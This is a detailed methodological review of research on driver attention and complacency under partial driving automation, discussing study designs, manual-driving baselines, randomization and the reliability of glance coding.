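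A newer study, *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025), covered far more miles. It followed 27 drivers for 14 months as they drove 354,768 miles with a partial automation system engaged, and found that they were highly responsive to the system's attention reminders. The 5,913 trips averaged 60 automated miles each, so most of the miles probably came from long highway drives. The average in Perez and colleagues' fleet was 7.2 minutes of automation, or about 8 miles at 65 mph. Responding to a reminder also requires only noticing the reminder, whereas catching a mistake by the system requires noticing something on the road.

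Researchers can measure glances without waiting for a mistake, so a lack of failures does not bias the percentage of time that drivers look away. But it makes it hard to tell how much that percentage matters. A study may correctly find that drivers look at the road 80% of the time on an easy highway, where that is enough, but this would not show whether 80% is enough at a busy junction. Readers who apply the highway's safety record to the junction will understate complacency.

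Researchers could get more tests by staging failures on a test track, though drivers may expect them there. On public roads, researchers can get more tests from the system's own dropouts.

### Super Cruise on mapped highways

In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer used such dropouts. They lent a 2018 Cadillac CT6 for a month each to 14 Boston-area drivers whose regular commutes included highway driving. The car's Super Cruise system monitors the driver's head position with a camera during hands-free driving. It is geofenced, meaning it works only within a mapped area, in this case limited-access highways.

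Over 5,514 miles, Super Cruise issued 265 immediate takeover requests, about one every 21 miles. The causes included failures of the automation, changes in conditions such as entering a construction zone, and drivers accelerating beyond what the system could handle. Individual drivers received between 0 and 52 requests. ACC usually stayed on after a request, but in 11% of the analyzed cases the car returned directly to manual driving.

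In the five seconds before a request to take back control, 83% of drivers' glances were toward the road and 8% toward the instrument panel. In the five seconds afterward, 68% were toward the road and 27% toward the panel. Gershon and colleagues suggest that drivers were looking for information about what had happened. Drivers may therefore have looked at the road less because of how the car presented the request rather than because of complacency.

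Drivers took 2.4 seconds to resume steering if their hands were off the wheel when the takeover request came, and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. At 65 mph, a car travels about 17 meters in the extra 0.6 seconds. But drivers chose when to let go of the wheel. They may have kept a hand on it where they expected trouble, and been more prepared to take over there anyway. If so, the comparison exaggerates the effect of hands-free driving.

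Gershon and colleagues also analyzed only 187 of the 265 requests, those in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds. The second condition excludes cases in which the system dropped out soon after the driver switched it on. Such cases may be most common on difficult stretches of road.

These dropouts are better tests than uneventful miles, but they only test how drivers respond to an alert. Every event by definition included a request to take over, so the study could not show whether drivers would notice a hazard the system had missed. The findings also apply only to mapped highways. Super Cruise did not drive on city streets, so reweighting the data cannot produce an estimate for them.

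Perez and colleagues found more varied reasons for takeovers in their fleet. Drivers mostly overrode the automation by braking or accelerating, and rarely by steering. The most common takeover requests were requests to intervene, followed by requests to put hands on the wheel. Perez and colleagues saw some evidence of potential misuse, though Safe-D, the university research center that published the study, says excessive misuse may be less common than initially expected. Most of the use was on motorways, so this conclusion applies mainly to them.

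### City streets

Anderson and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on surface streets. Their segments came from approaches at 20 to 55 mph. The table shows how the Tesla owners behaved in three situations. "Looking away" means looking anywhere but straight ahead, and "hands off the wheel" includes steering with only the fingers, a wrist or an arm.

| Situation | Extra time looking away with automation on, per 30 seconds | Hands off, automation on | Hands off, automation off |
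|---|---|---|---|
| No intersection | 2.89 seconds | 83% | 46% |
| Straight through an intersection | 3.72 seconds | 60% | 38% |
| Turning at an intersection | 0.31 seconds (not significant) | 16% | 34% |

The owners also looked away more on city streets when the automation was on, at least when going straight. Some of the extra time at intersections could have been useful scanning, because this measure counts a look toward cross traffic as looking away. But when the researchers counted only glances unrelated to driving, owners going straight through an intersection made about 2.5 more of them per half-minute with the automation on. Owners made fewer of these glances at intersections when driving manually, but with the automation on, the number dropped only when they turned.

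The result for turns provides little evidence about systems that can turn by themselves. These Teslas had ACC and some form of lane centering or lane keeping, and the owners usually had a hand on the wheel during turns, so they were probably doing most of the steering.

The owners' longest glances away were about a third of a second longer when the average speed was below 37 mph than when it was above. General Motors, which employed one of the report's authors, was interested in that threshold for proprietary reasons, so it is unclear whether another threshold would have given the same result.

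The same study allows a rough comparison between highways and streets. With the automation on, the share of time owners spent on glances unrelated to driving was 9.5 percentage points higher on limited-access roads (approximate 95% interval, 4 to 15) and 3.0 points higher on surface streets (0 to 6). The difference between the two increases was statistically significant for this measure but not for the others.

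Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers cut the video. To match the ten-second highway clips, they used only the last ten seconds of each street segment, when a third of the cars were at or near an intersection. Over the full 30 seconds, the increase on surface streets was 6.3 points, although that figure gives more weight to turns. Based on these figures, the increase on surface streets is between a third and two-thirds of the highway increase.

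That is a reasonable first guess for systems that mainly keep the car in its lane, but it comes from 12 Tesla owners around Washington, D.C. They are probably the same 12 that Dunn and colleagues studied, which would mean the two studies are not independent evidence. Changes over time may carry over even less well. In the Utah drives, attention under automation fell after six weeks of practice, at least on the less demanding roads. Applying highway results directly to cities would probably overstate how much more drivers look away under automation, but understate the danger of each glance away, because pedestrians and cross traffic leave less time to recover.

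Newer systems change how drivers choose when to use automation. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in which the driver enters a destination and must supervise while the car steers, chooses lanes and handles intersections all the way there. Drivers who use it this way choose whole trips rather than easy stretches of highway, so more of the difficult driving happens with the automation on.

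*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews conducted in 2024 with 17 FSD users. Several used the system at least 90% of the time, and one used it between 25% and 49% of the time. The interviews describe how people use the system but cannot show how often drivers look away from the road.

Heavy use of the automation also reverses the selection problem, because manual driving becomes the unusual part. Suppose a driver looks away 20% of the time on ordinary streets and 8% of the time at a few awkward junctions, whether or not the automation is on. If the driver takes over only at those junctions, a simple comparison will show the driver looking away 12 percentage points more with the automation on, even though the automation has no effect. Reweighting cannot fix this, because there is no manual driving on ordinary streets and no automated driving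 at the junctions.

NHTSA's new naturalistic study may provide better evidence on attention. The six models in Fincannon and Weaver's *Field Data Collection with Consumer Available Driver Support Systems* include a Tesla Model 3 with FSD, and a camera in each car will record the driver's face. If the researchers also record road type, traffic and the points where drivers take over, they can compare how the same people supervise the system on highways and on city streets.

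## Whether there is a manual-driving baseline

People also look away from the road when they drive manually, so the percentage of time they watch the road with automation on means little without a manual-driving comparison. In *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, Morando and Victor studied stretches in which drivers look back and forth between the road and something else. Drivers' eyes were on the path ahead about 50% of the time during these stretches, compared with about 80% in routine driving. The lower percentage did not differ between manual and automated driving, so it was not specific to automation.

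The ten commuters in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead, 6 points below Morando and Victor's figure for routine driving (80%). In a 2021 study of Autopilot by Morando and colleagues, drivers watched the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% with Autopilot on. None of these comparisons shows how Autopilot affected the ten commuters.

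Studies use several kinds of comparison, and each has its own weakness.

| Comparison | Main weakness | Effect on apparent complacency |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary inattention looks like an effect of automation | Overstates it if readers assume that manual drivers always watch the road |
| Figures from other studies | Different drivers, roads and coding rules | Either direction |
| Other drivers | Different habits and cars | Either direction |
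| Same driver before receiving the car | The season, the car and awareness of the cameras also change | Either direction |
| Same driver just after switching off | Attention is unusual around a takeover | Either direction |
| Matched stretches of road | Drivers had reasons to leave the automation off | Usually overstates it |
| Mode assigned at random | Habits can carry over from one mode to the other | Understates it if inattentive habits carry over |

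### Other studies, other drivers and earlier months

Using figures from other studies as the manual-driving baseline can reverse the sign of a result. Dunn and colleagues found performance errors, such as failing to signal, at a rate of 1.6% to 1.7% in both of their data sets. The rate in SHRP 2 was 4.8%, which makes drivers with automation look more careful. But judgment errors were more common than in an earlier analysis, probably because Dunn and colleagues' drivers sped more often. That comparison makes automation appear to worsen judgment, even though the owners among these drivers made fewer judgment errors with it on than with it off.

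Comparing separate groups within one study keeps the cameras and coding rules the same, but drivers differ a lot in the percentage of time they look away from the road. If that percentage has a standard deviation of 8 points across drivers, comparing 20 drivers with automation to 20 without gives a margin of error of about ±5 points. Comparing 20 drivers with themselves gives a margin of about ±2.2 points if the effect of automation has a standard deviation of 5 points across drivers. One advantage of separate groups is that drivers who have never used automation cannot have picked up habits from it.

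Recording the same drivers before they receive the car provides a baseline free of habits they form with it, but other conditions also change between the two recordings. For example, drivers might look away 14% of the time in their own cars in winter, and 20% in summer in a loaned car with the automation on. If a second group gets the same loaned car with the automation disabled and its figure rises from 14% to 17%, then 3 points of the first group's 6-point rise are not due to automation. A study without the second group would wrongly count those 3 points as complacency.

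A study can also use the start of the trial as its baseline, but this measures change over time with the automation on, not the difference between automated and manual driving. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Reagan says that signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist became more than twice as likely over the month. He also says that, by then, drivers were over 12 times as likely to let go of the wheel completely as they were in manual driving. In group A of the Volvo trial, distraction with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight was 3.3 times its earlier level but only 1.1 times the manual level in that fortnight.

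### The MIT vigilance study

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, by Fridman and colleagues, reported the best-known reassuring result about Autopilot, but it had no comparison with manual driving. It studied 21 Teslas, 16 with first-generation Autopilot hardware and five with second-generation hardware, according to extracts in *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*, a Tesla Motors Club forum thread. The cars covered 323,384 miles, including 112,427 on Autopilot.

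To find challenging moments, the researchers annotated 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and left out those that were hard to judge, including all those after sunset. They found what they called a "tricky situation" in 8,729 cases. Several people reviewed the driver's response in each case until they agreed on whether it was timely, and they judged the driver functionally vigilant every time.

*MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly different total of 8,682 situations. It reports that in 90.6% of cases drivers acted before the situation developed, and in 4.5% they reacted promptly. No response was late or missing, and the remaining 4.9% were classed as "other".

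Fridman and colleagues concluded that drivers did not trust Autopilot so much that their vigilance degraded significantly. But the study did not measure the same drivers' vigilance in manual driving, so it cannot show whether vigilance degraded. The drivers anticipated 90.6% of hazards with Autopilot on, which would be a noticeable drop if they anticipate 97% of comparable hazards in manual driving, but an improvement if they anticipate 85%.

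The cars covered about 211,000 miles without Autopilot, which could have provided data for a comparison. But manual driving has no disengagements to start from, so the researchers would have had to search both modes for the same kind of event, such as a car ahead braking sharply. Their definition of functional vigilance also makes a comparison difficult. As quoted in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*, it includes the ability to choose when and where to hand over to the automation, a choice that doesn't exist in manual driving.

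Even with a manual baseline, the absence of late responses would be weak evidence against degradation. If drivers responded too late to one tricky situation in 10,000 when driving manually, and automation doubled this to one in 5,000, there would still be a 17% chance of finding no late responses in 8,729 situations. The share of situations that drivers anticipate would be a more useful measure, because it is far enough below 100% to rise or fall.

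The missing baseline does not undermine the finding that these drivers often supervised Autopilot successfully. They responded in time to thousands of difficult moments, which is good evidence that Autopilot owners do not generally stop paying attention. Their responses do not show how much they looked away between those moments.

Fridman and colleagues list five caveats of their own:

- The data set is too small to infer safety from crashes.
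- The findings may not apply to other drivers or other versions of Autopilot.
- The data exclude challenging situations in which Autopilot stayed on.
- The critical signals depend on human annotation.
- The results do not mean that systems for managing drivers' attention would bring no benefit.

The third caveat is the most serious for the claim about vigilance. If drivers noticed 8,700 of 10,000 difficult situations and switched Autopilot off in time, and the car happened to cope with the other 1,300, the study would record a success rate of 100% even though drivers had noticed only 87% of the situations. A manual baseline would not fix this, because the study would still leave out the 1,300 situations that drivers didn't notice.

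Fridman and colleagues also accept that, across a fleet, a minority who misuse the system could offset the vigilance of the majority. The Drive adds that owners recruited through pro-Tesla forums might deliberately drive safely for the study. Comparing Autopilot with manual driving would remove that bias only if the owners were equally careful in both modes, which is doubtful if they saw the study as a test of Autopilot.

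To explain their result, Fridman and colleagues suggest that drivers may have learned the system's limits by exploring them, and that frequent problems may have kept drivers alert. A participant who commented below Rei's summary described learning that Autopilot handled the crest of a rise poorly, which fits the first explanation.

Tricky situations arose once every 9.2 miles of daytime Autopilot driving, or about every nine minutes at 60 mph. Fridman and colleagues note that laboratory studies often raise failure rates artificially, to as much as one every 3.5 or 30 minutes. The rate of tricky situations with Autopilot was within that range, although a tricky situation is not always a failure of the automation. Drivers who encounter a problem every nine minutes may be much more watchful than drivers whose system goes wrong once every few weeks.

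### On and off in the same commute

Gaspar and Carney did compare driving with Autopilot on and off. With it on, the ten commuters made longer single glances away from the road and had a longer maximum total eyes-off-road time during a cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney suggest that drivers may be more willing to take unusually long looks away when automation is on. An average such as the 74% could easily hide this, because a few long glances hardly change it.

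Drivers were told to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable, so those who followed the instruction closely would have driven manually mainly when using Autopilot felt uncomfortable, for example in heavy traffic or near roadworks. Drivers probably look away less in those conditions with or without automation, so using this manual driving as the baseline is likely to overstate complacency.

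Maximum values also depend on how much driving the researchers examine. If clusters last 2 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, the longest of 20 will average about 7.2 seconds and the longest of 100 about 10.4 seconds. A mode with five times as many clusters would therefore seem to have longer lapses even if nothing else differed. Comparing maximums is fair only if both modes contribute similar amounts of driving.

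*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* (Noble, Miles and colleagues, 2021) compared driving with the automation systems active to driving with them available but inactive. Its 148 observations came from 19 drivers, an average of about eight each. Drivers spent more time looking away and were more likely to browse on their phones when the systems were active.

Drivers' reasons for leaving the automation off could explain part of the difference. The result is also not independent of Dunn and colleagues' findings, because the owners in both analyses came from the Virginia Connected Corridors study. The two analyses sampled the same recordings in different ways, so their similar results are less convincing than agreement between two separate groups of drivers would be.

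### What matching leaves out

Dunn and colleagues matched owners' samples by day, time and speed, and took no more than one sample from any trip, so a single long phone call could not appear in several samples. Anderson and colleagues also matched their city-street segments on several criteria, including time of day.

In *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, Morando found that drivers' glances depended closely on whether they were following another car and on the lighting, as well as on automation. Two stretches driven at the same hour and speed may still differ in whether there is a car ahead.

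Suppose drivers look away 16% of the time when following a car and 24% when the road ahead is clear, whether or not the automation is on. If they are following a car in 60% of the automated samples and 40% of the manual ones, they will look away 19.2% of the time with the automation on and 20.8% with it off. The study would understate complacency by 1.6 points even though its samples matched on time and speed.

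Matching on speed can introduce a bias of its own, because automation may change how fast people drive. Klauer and colleagues found that newcomers drove 4.6 mph faster on average with automation on. If a driver normally does 65 mph manually and 70 mph with automation, a manual sample at 70 mph is unusual and may come from an emptier road, where the driver feels freer to look away. That would raise inattention in the manual baseline and hide some of the effect of automation.

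### Just after switching off

Comparing the seconds before and after a driver switches the automation off avoids some of these problems, because the driver and trip are the same and the road has usually changed little. Morando and colleagues took this approach in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, which is based on 290 occasions when highway drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations.

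Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot active than without it, while glances at the road lasted about as long in both modes. The longer glances away alone reduce the share of time spent watching the road. A driver who alternates between 4 seconds on the road and 1 second away looks away 20% of the time. Lengthening the glances away to 1.5 seconds raises that to 27%.

With Autopilot active, drivers also made fewer driving-related glances away from the road, such as mirror checks. Their most frequent and longest glances away were unrelated to driving and went downward or to the center console. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds. CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot* wrongly reports that 22% of drivers looked away for that long. The 22% is a share of glances, and almost every driver could have made at least one of the long ones.

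Drivers do not switch automation off at random moments, which weakens this comparison. A driver who plans to leave at the next exit has to look up, check the mirrors and find a gap before taking over. In Fridman and colleagues' data, drivers anticipated most of the tricky situations that came with a disengagement. Drivers will therefore often be more attentive in the last seconds of automated driving than in the minutes before, which makes them look less complacent than they are.

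The first seconds of manual driving are also unusual. The driver has just taken over the steering and may be changing lanes or slowing for an exit, so this is a poor time to reach for a phone. If drivers watch the road more during these seconds than in settled manual driving, the comparison overstates complacency.

Let *b* be the extra attention just before switching off and *a* the extra attention just afterward, both in percentage points of time looking at the road. Then:

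Measured drop = true drop + a − b

Suppose drivers look at the road 78% of the time in settled manual driving and 70% with the automation on, a true drop of 8 points. The measured drop is 2 points if *b* is 10 and *a* is 4, but 16 points if *b* is 2 and *a* is 10. Researchers who measure only the short period around the takeover cannot tell which case they have.

The extra term *a* can be negative, as it was when drivers checked the instrument panel after Super Cruise's takeover requests. Drivers have less reason to check the panel when they start the takeover themselves, though they may still look down to confirm that the system is off.

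Leaving out the seconds on either side of the switch would reduce both distortions. The manual driving would then have to come from later in the trip, when the driver may have reached an exit ramp or a city street. Researchers would need to choose cases where the driver stayed on the same highway, and these may be a minority if most people switch off the automation to leave it.

### When manual driving changes too

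Weeks of using automation may also change how people drive without it. Someone who gets used to reading messages with the automation on may start doing so with it off. Someone else may save messages for automated stretches and become more attentive when driving manually. In both cases, the automation has changed the manual driving that is supposed to serve as the baseline.

Let I₀ be the percentage of time a driver would be inattentive without ever having had automation. I_on and I_off are the percentages with the automation on and off after some weeks of use. The measured effect is then:

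I_on − I_off = (I_on − I₀) − (I_off − I₀)

When a study subtracts current inattention in manual driving from inattention with automation, the result is the change from the original manual level minus any change in manual driving itself. The study therefore understates complacency if inattention in manual driving has risen from that original level, and overstates complacency if it has fallen.

The table shows this for a driver who was inattentive 15% of the time before getting automation and is now inattentive 21% of the time with it on. The driver uses automation for 40% of driving time.

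| Manual driving after some weeks | I_off | Measured effect | True effect with automation on | Change over all driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15% | +6 points | +6 points | +2.4 points |
| More inattentive | 20% | +1 point | +6 points | +5.4 points |
| Less inattentive | 11% | +10 points | +6 points | 0 points |

The measured effect is largest for the driver whose overall inattention has not changed and smallest for the driver whose overall inattention has risen most. The zero in the last column does not necessarily mean that the third driver is as safe as before, because the inattention has moved to stretches where the automation is on. Whether that makes the driver more or less safe depends on how well the system performs there.

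There are signs that the manual-driving baseline is contaminated in both directions. Klauer and colleagues' newcomers did fewer risky tasks with the automation off as they gained experience, so part of the widening gap between the modes came from the baseline. In the Volvo trial, distraction during manual driving rose in groups A and C, which would reduce the measured effect of Pilot Assist, though it may have risen because drivers became less aware of the cameras.

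Long-term owners are the hardest case, because their manual driving may have changed before the study began. The owners in Dunn and colleagues' study already had their cars when it started, most for at least three months. Video from these cars cannot recover I₀. Researchers would need recordings of the same people from before they bought the car, or a comparison with similar people who had never used automation.

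### Assigning the mode at random

Some experiments already assign the driving mode instead of letting drivers choose it. In *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop*, Biondi, Lohani and colleagues recorded physiological and behavioral measures while people drove a Tesla Model S both with Autopilot and manually. The Utah drives, described in AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, had a manual baseline in both sessions, so researchers can see whether manual driving changed between sessions.

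The order of the drives matters in experiments where each person drives both manually and with automation. If people look away 3 points more on their second drive simply because they have relaxed, and everyone drives manually first, the experiment will overstate complacency by 3 points. Having half the drivers start in each mode cancels this effect out on average.

Researchers could study ordinary driving by lending people a car for several months and deciding at random each week, rather than each trip, whether the automation is available. They could then compare all highway driving in weeks with and without it. Drivers slowly become less aware of the cameras, but this would affect both kinds of week about equally.

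Comparing weeks when automation is available with weeks when it is not measures the effect of having it available. For example, drivers might look away 17% of the time on highways in weeks with automation and 14% in weeks without, a difference of 3 points. If they use the automation for 60% of their highway time when it is available, and its availability does not affect the rest of their driving, the average effect during use is 3 / 0.6 = 5 points.

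Contamination could still bias the result. A phone habit learned in an automation week may last into the next manual week and make the effect look too small. A driver who expects the automation back on Monday may save messages until then, which makes the effect look too large. Using longer blocks or leaving out the first few days of each would help, but both would reduce the number of usable comparisons in a trial of fixed length.

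Randomizing drivers instead of weeks, so that each person either has automation for the whole trial or never has it, would prevent habits from carrying over but require many more people. With the standard deviations used earlier, a margin of ±2 points needs about 24 drivers if each drives in both modes, and about 246 if half of them never get the automation. Recording everyone driving manually first, then comparing how much each group changes, could reduce the 246 to about 96 if those changes also have a standard deviation of 5 points.

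Randomly assigning when drivers use the automation would make some of the driving artificial. People would sometimes have to drive manually on the long, empty highways where they most want the automation, and they may be more bored or tired than drivers who never expected to have it. Frequent switching between modes could keep drivers from forming the habits that owners develop over months. Drivers would also know which mode they had been assigned, so they might still be more careful on camera in one mode than in the other.

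## Turning video into glance data

Even in a randomized trial, someone has to decide where the driver was looking in each stretch of video. Researchers have to choose camera positions, a sampling rate, a list of gaze regions, a minimum glance duration, and rules for when the eyes are moving or out of sight. Any of these choices can change the reported glance percentages. Coding errors usually make the automation's effect look smaller than it is if they are equally common with the automation on and off, but they can bias the estimate in either direction if they are more common in one mode.

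### From camera to label

In the Tesla trial, Mueller and colleagues pointed cameras at the driver's face, the driver's seat area, the central screen and the road ahead. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and trained coders labeled eyes, hands and secondary tasks frame by frame. In the Volvo trial, Reagan and colleagues filmed drivers from above. That angle shows phones and food well but the eyes poorly, and the coders recorded activities rather than glances.

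The two trials therefore measured different things. A driver who stares into an empty lap counts as looking away in the Tesla data but not as distracted in the Volvo data. A driver who holds a phone while watching the road counts as distracted in the Volvo data but as looking at the road in the Tesla data. Over all driving modes in the Volvo trial, group C spent 22.6% of its time on visual-manual tasks and group A 13.4%. Holding a phone accounts for 7.1 points of that 9.2-point difference, and a driver can hold a phone without looking at it.

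The Volvo team also reduced its video from 30 samples a second to one. This loses little information about the share of time spent on a task, because neighboring frames are nearly always alike, but much more about how long each episode lasted. At one sample a second, a 1.8-second glance and a 2.2-second glance each cover exactly two samples four times out of five. Such data could not support a count of glances longer than two seconds, which other studies use as a sign of danger.

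Behaviors in the Volvo trial also had to last at least half a second to count. Suppose a driver touches the controls 60 times an hour in both modes, for 0.4 seconds each time in manual driving and 0.6 seconds with the automation on. The touches take up 0.67% and 1% of the time, a difference of a third of a percentage point. With a half-second minimum, the manual touches are not counted and the difference becomes a full point, so the rule overstates complacency. If the touches were shorter with the automation on, the rule would understate complacency.

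Hands can be as hard to code as eyes. The Volvo coders saw the driver only once a second, often in dark clothing against a dark interior, and found it hard to tell steering with a knee from not steering at all. They counted a knee or leg on the wheel as steering. Knee steering was also a problem in the Tesla trial, where drivers stopped 126 of the 3,858 attention reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Mueller and colleagues counted any touch by a hand as a hand on the wheel, while Anderson and colleagues counted steering with only the fingers or a wrist as hands off. A driver steering with only the fingers would therefore raise the hands-off figure in Anderson's study but lower it in Mueller's.

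### What counts as the road

Coders assign each glance to a region from a fixed list. In the Tesla trial, glances at the forward view, mirrors and side windows counted as on-road, while glances down or over the shoulder counted as off-road. Mueller and colleagues counted over-the-shoulder glances as off-road because drivers sometimes turned to talk to passengers or reach into the back. But drivers also look over a shoulder to check a blind spot, so this rule counts some careful driving as inattention.

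Dunn and colleagues' coders, by contrast, counted only the windshield as on-road. Suppose a driver spends 4% of the time checking mirrors in manual driving, but with the automation on spends 2% checking mirrors and 2% looking at a phone. If only the windshield counts as on-road, the measured off-road glance time does not change, and the study understates complacency. It would rise by 2 percentage points if mirrors also counted as on-road.

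The Model 3 adds another difficulty because its central touchscreen is also its instrument panel. It shows speed, Autopilot status, attention reminders, maps and music, often at the same time. Coders could not tell whether a driver was checking that the steering was still active or choosing a song. Mueller and colleagues coded the display as a separate region and classed looking at or touching it as driving-related.

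How researchers treat that region can decide whether they find a trend. Around first-stage reminders, time spent looking down or over the shoulder rose 9 points over the month, while time spent looking at the display fell 8 points. A study that combined the two as "away from the road" would have found almost no change. Separating them shows a shift from the screen to other places, though drivers may previously have used part of the lost screen time for music rather than for checking Autopilot.

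The display also makes glances during a reminder harder to interpret, as the instrument panel did with Super Cruise's takeover requests. Drivers looked at the road about 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it. But that reminder appears only on the display, and the share of time drivers spent looking there rose from 12% to 32%. The road and the display together accounted for 89% of glance time before the reminder and 88% during it.

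Coding by direction has a similar weakness on bends. As *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* points out, this approach typically defines the relevant area as "forward", regardless of where the information the driver needs is. A glance into a sharp left-hand bend may therefore get the same code as a glance at a shop.

### Eyes in motion and second opinions

Eyes take time to move between locations, and coders need a rule for classifying that time. *Comparing Three Methods of Eye-Glance Transition Coding* (2016), a report based on SHRP 2 video, tested three. The destination method adds the movement to the glance after it, the origin method adds it to the glance before it, and the transition method codes it separately.

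A driver's gaze might move from the road to a phone, stay there for 1.9 seconds and move back, with each movement taking 0.2 seconds. The destination method adds the outward movement to the phone glance and the origin method adds the return, so both record 2.1 seconds. The transition method records 1.9 seconds. Only the first two methods would count this glance as longer than two seconds.

The choice of rule affects averages less. Five trained analysts and an expert coded 90 stretches of video, 30 with each method, and the methods gave similar figures for the percentage of time not looking forward and for average glance length. The methods differed more in how long coding took. The report recommends allowing 10 minutes of work per minute of video for the origin method, 12 for the destination method and 14 for the transition method. With the origin method, coding every glance in the Volvo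 trial's 139 hours of video would have taken about 1,390 hours, which helps explain why most studies code only samples of their video.

Because coding video depends so much on judgment, studies usually have a second person check some of it. In the Tesla trial, a senior annotator reviewed a random 30% of the coded segments, and the annotation lead at MIT reviewed a further 10%. This can catch careless mistakes, but Mueller and colleagues report no agreement statistic, so readers cannot tell how often the reviewers changed a label. Reagan and colleagues also give no agreement figure when they describe their coding.

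*Does order matter?*, an on-road study of glance duration, used two independent coders and a third who settled their differences, including any timing gap of more than 200 milliseconds. This produces a single clean data set in which agreement is perfect by definition, so readers can't tell from it how hard the judgments were.

Cooper and colleagues took the most care to keep coders' expectations from biasing the comparison between modes. They covered the automation indicators on the monitor with painter's tape while coders marked everything else, then removed it for a second pass to record whether the automation was on. Coders could still guess the mode when a driver's hands were off the wheel. More than one person coded 388 of the 670 videos.

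### How much coders agree

Simple percentage agreement flatters coders when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the share of frames on which two coders agree, and p_c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

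Suppose two coders each mark 80% of frames "on road" and agree on 90% of all frames. By chance, both would mark "on road" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of frames and "away" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so p_c is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. If each coder instead marked 95% of frames "on road", 90% agreement would mean that they never agreed on an "away" frame, and kappa would be −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

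Published figures for coder agreement on glances are scarce, and they vary with the task. In the comparison of transition methods, agreement among analysts and with the expert averaged about 88%, though the expert's codes were themselves judgments. *The Effects of an In-vehicle Collision Warning System*, a study of older drivers' head movements at intersections, reported agreement of only 76.6% in a pilot, and the researchers needed three more meetings to agree on a common interpretation. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* used a single experienced coder, so it has no measure of agreement between coders. The coder had to rely on head position because the video did not show eye movements well enough.

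Cooper and colleagues, who coded secondary tasks such as texting rather than glances, required a kappa of at least 0.6 on their raw codes and report values above 0.9 after combining codes by task. Merging categories that coders often confused also improved agreement on gaze in *Task-related gaze control in human crowd navigation*, a study of people walking, where kappa between pairs of coders rose from 0.58–0.74 to 0.66–0.76.

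Wang and Zhou audited a different kind of label in ADAS-TO, the collection of openpilot clips. Reviewers who could not see the original labels relabeled 325 clips. Their labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. The team did the audit itself and did not record who the reviewers were.

These labels describe the driving situation, such as a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light, not glances, but they determined which takeovers entered the analysis. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 56%. With the mix of labels in the full collection, chance agreement would be only 27%, and 79.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. The audited clips must therefore have been less varied than the full collection, or the audit must have used broader categories. In either case, about one clip in five got a different label the second time.

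### When coders agree on the wrong answer

Coders can agree closely and still be wrong, because an awkward camera angle can lead them to make the same mistake. Jansen, van der Kint and Hermens (2020), in *Does agreement mean accuracy?*, tested this with video for which the drivers' true glance locations were known. Three drivers of different heights sat in a parked truck and looked at numbered notes in 19 places for two seconds each. Ten people without specific training then watched the clips and identified where the drivers were looking.

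The coders identified the glance location correctly 44% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two coders, was 0.39, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually treat as the lowest acceptable value. When coders were paired at random in a simulation, the two gave the same answer 42.8% of the time, and 36.6% of those shared answers were wrong. When Jansen and colleagues merged the locations into five broad regions, accuracy rose to 75–80%, depending on how they drew the regions.

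In a study of automation, the effect of a coding mistake can depend on what the scheme counts as looking at the road. Coders recognized fewer than a quarter of the looks through the center or right of the windshield, and often mistook them for looks at the right-hand mirrors. This mistake would be harmless in the Tesla trial's scheme, which counts both as looking at the road, but a scheme that counts only the windshield would wrongly record the driver as looking away.

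Coders were good at spotting glances at the center console only with the tall driver, probably because a tall person tilts the head further to see it. If the same happens in cars, any increase in console glances with automation on would look smaller in short drivers than in tall ones.

These results suggest that glance coding in car studies may contain errors, but they can't be used to estimate how large those errors are. The coders had little experience and saw only the driver, whereas professional coders also see the road and know what the car is doing. Trucks also have more mirrors for coders to confuse. But the task was easier than coding real driving in other ways, because the truck stood in a well-lit garage and real glances are often much shorter than two seconds.

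People label gaze much more accurately when an eye tracker has already recorded where it fell. In *eyeNotate*, an evaluation of software for labeling such recordings, three trained annotators were about 95% accurate, with a kappa of at least 0.9. In 14 cases, all three agreed on a label that differed from the reference, and the reference was wrong. So the main difficulty in driving studies is reading gaze from a face.

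### What coding errors do to the comparison

Two numbers describe how well coders separate looking away from looking at the road. Sensitivity is the share of truly "away" frames that they mark "away", and specificity is the share of truly "on road" frames that they mark "on road". If a driver really looks away for a share *p* of the time, the recorded share is:

recorded = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

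Suppose drivers look away 30% of the time with the automation on and 20% in manual driving. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the recorded share with automation is 0.85 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 29%. For manual driving it is 0.85 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 21%. The table shows how the 10-point gap changes when the error rates also differ between modes.

| Coding errors | Automation on | Manual | Gap |
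|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.95 in both modes | 29% | 21% | 8 points |
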